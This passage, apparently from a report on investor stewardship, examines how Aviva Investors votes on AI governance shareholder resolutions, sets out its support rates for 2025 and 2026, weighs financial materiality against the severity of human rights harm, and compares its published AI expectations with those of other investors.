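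Aviva Investors was still much more willing to support AI resolutions than the largest US managers. The 15 European managers in the study backed 77% of the resolutions on average, compared with 30% for the 20 US managers. Every European manager was above the US average. BlackRock supported one of the 15 resolutions, while Vanguard and State Street supported none.

These votes may not cover every Aviva Investors fund. Stewart and Meng recorded how most of each manager's funds voted, and Aviva Investors has delegated the management of some funds to other firms, including Schroders, MFS and Fidelity, which vote under their own policies. Schroders, which runs an Aviva Investors fund that invests in large US companies, opposed both the committee change and the impact assessment at Alphabet in 2024. A saver who chose a fund because of Aviva Investors' stance on AI would need to check who votes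 the fund's shares.

### The voting record in 2025 and 2026

Resolutions on AI governance became more common in the first half of 2026 even though the total number of shareholder resolutions fell.

| Type of resolution | First half of 2025: number | Supported | First half of 2026: number | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 104 | 54.8% | 90 | 38.9% |
| Social | 168 | 36.3% | 138 | 24.6% |
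| Governance | 622 | 33.1% | 417 | 45.6% |
| All, including miscellaneous | 904 | 36.1% | 649 | 39.9% |

The firm supported about 190 governance resolutions in 2026, down from about 206 the year before. Its support rate still rose because there were far fewer governance resolutions to vote on. For social resolutions, the support rate fell, and the number supported dropped from about 61 to about 34.

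The 2025 baseline for Aviva Investors' support of social resolutions is uncertain because the firm has published two figures for the first half of that year. In August 2025 it reported supporting 46% of 138 resolutions, but a year later it reported 36.3% of 168 for the same period. Both figures amount to just over 60 resolutions supported, and the firm did not explain why the totals differ. Support fell in 2026 by 21 percentage points from the first figure, or 12 from the second.

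The 2025 article also gave a rate of 58% for the first half of 2024, so the decline began before 2026. Average market support for social resolutions was lower, at 12.6% in the first half of 2024 and 8.6% a year later.

A lower support rate does not prove that Aviva Investors became less concerned about people, because the proposals change every year. In November 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave companies more freedom to keep shareholder resolutions off the ballot. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) describes one ballot with proposals on visas, human rights in Gaza, hate speech, privacy, child safety and climate goals. An overall support rate for such a mixture is a poor guide to any single issue.

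The label on a resolution also affects how to read these figures. PRI's resolution database classes a later request for an impact assessment of Alphabet's advertising as "social". The request won 14.29% support, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices at Alphabet*. The database gives the same label to a request that Microsoft assess how well it prevents customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights, which won 26.34%, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. Aviva Investors' statement that it widely supported resolutions on AI governance may not cover proposals like these.

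### Severity of harm and financial materiality

The UNGPs put the most severe harms first, whereas Aviva Investors said in its review of the 2026 season that it focused on financially material issues. When it evaluates the results of shareholder resolutions, it concentrates on material ones with high support, because the board's response may affect Aviva Investors' investment decisions.

On AI, the two approaches often lead to the same vote. Stewart and Meng found no manager that opposed an AI resolution on the ground that the issue was immaterial. Opponents said existing disclosure was good enough, or that the request was too specific or burdensome.

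A harm can be severe for people but cost the company little. Suppose a technology company with annual revenue of £50 billion earns £5 million, or 0.01% of that, from software that a government uses to detect benefit fraud. The software wrongly flags 500 poor families, who lose the money they live on and probably cannot sue. Under the UNGPs, this harm is a priority because it is grave and hard to reverse. An analyst looking for effects on the share price could reasonably ignore it.

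The argument for putting financial materiality first is that an asset manager votes with other people's money. Its clients want a pension or a return on their savings, and they disagree about social questions, so a manager that used their shares to pursue its own moral priorities would exceed its mandate. Aviva Investors says its main objective in voting and engagement is always to act in the interests of clients and beneficiaries, and that it tries to prioritise engagement where it is most likely to benefit clients. Analysts also have limited time, and a month spent on the benefits software would leave less for a risk that could halve the value of a large holding.

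One reply is that harm to people tends to cost companies money later, through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Aviva Investors used this reasoning on Costco, citing both severe abuse and the legal risk from a forthcoming EU due diligence law. Shareholders who wanted an impact assessment at Alphabet made a similar case. Advertising made up more than 75% of the company's revenue in 2023, so new rules on targeted advertising could be expensive.

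Another reply is that a large investor, such as a pension fund, owns shares in many companies. If one of them profits from AI that spreads misinformation or discriminates, that AI may harm the others and the wider economy. Majority Action calls this a system-level risk.

Neither reply helps the 500 families, because their loss may never reach the company's accounts and is too small to affect the economy. The stronger reason to act is that the responsibility to respect human rights does not depend on profit, and Aviva has accepted in its group policy that this responsibility covers its investments. Acting on it need not conflict with clients' interests, because a vote for a report produced at reasonable cost is unlikely to reduce returns noticeably. The conflict is more serious when the firm has to decide where to spend its analysts' time or whether to sell a profitable holding.

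British managers also have more legal room than American ones to consider environmental and social issues. Majority Action notes that UK and European rules include them in fiduciary duty more explicitly, while interpretations in the US have become narrower.

### Comparison with other investors

Some investors have gone further than Aviva Investors in publishing their expectations on AI. Legal & General and Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, have published separate documents on AI. Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, covers AI in its voting policy. Aviva Investors' *Policies* page listed no standalone AI document in August 2026.

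| Investor | AI document | Duty of the board | Link to votes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal & General | Standalone | Name a director or committee responsible for AI; train the board every year | Supports proposals for sufficient board oversight | Feedback and remediation when AI causes harm |
| Norges Bank Investment Management | Standalone | Be accountable for responsible development and use of AI | Judges proposals against its published expectations | Feedback and remediation when AI causes harm |
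| Railpen | Part of the voting policy | Have relevant expertise; consider a separate technology committee | May vote against the responsible director | Not in the AI passage |
| Aviva Investors | None listed | Be responsible for AI, according to articles and joint statements | Decides case by case | General request in the group policy; on AI, only through the coalition |

Railpen states most clearly when it would consider voting against a director. The company must have failed to meet Railpen's expectations, and there must be evidence of both "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance. The San Francisco Employees' Retirement System, a US public pension fund, also sets a condition for votes against directors over AI, but it requires material harm to shareholders. In the benefits example, Railpen could vote against the responsible director if the company's oversight was poor, while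 the San Francisco fund would have grounds to do so only if the scandal hurt the share price.

An investor with a published standard may still vote against a proposal. Legal & General opposed the proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI because it considered the existing board structure adequate. Norges Bank Investment Management supported between 40% and 60% of the AI resolutions that Stewart and Meng examined, which put it among the three least supportive European managers. It opposed the training data proposals at both Microsoft and Apple because it saw no significant gaps in how either company managed or reported the risk.

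A written standard makes votes easier to predict and challenge. A company can read Railpen's policy before its annual meeting and see which failings could lead Railpen not to support a director. A client of Norges Bank Investment Management or Legal & General can compare a vote with a published expectation. A client of Aviva Investors has to piece the standard together from articles, joint statements and past votes. This gives little certainty, as Aviva Investors' opposite decisions on training data at Microsoft and Apple show.
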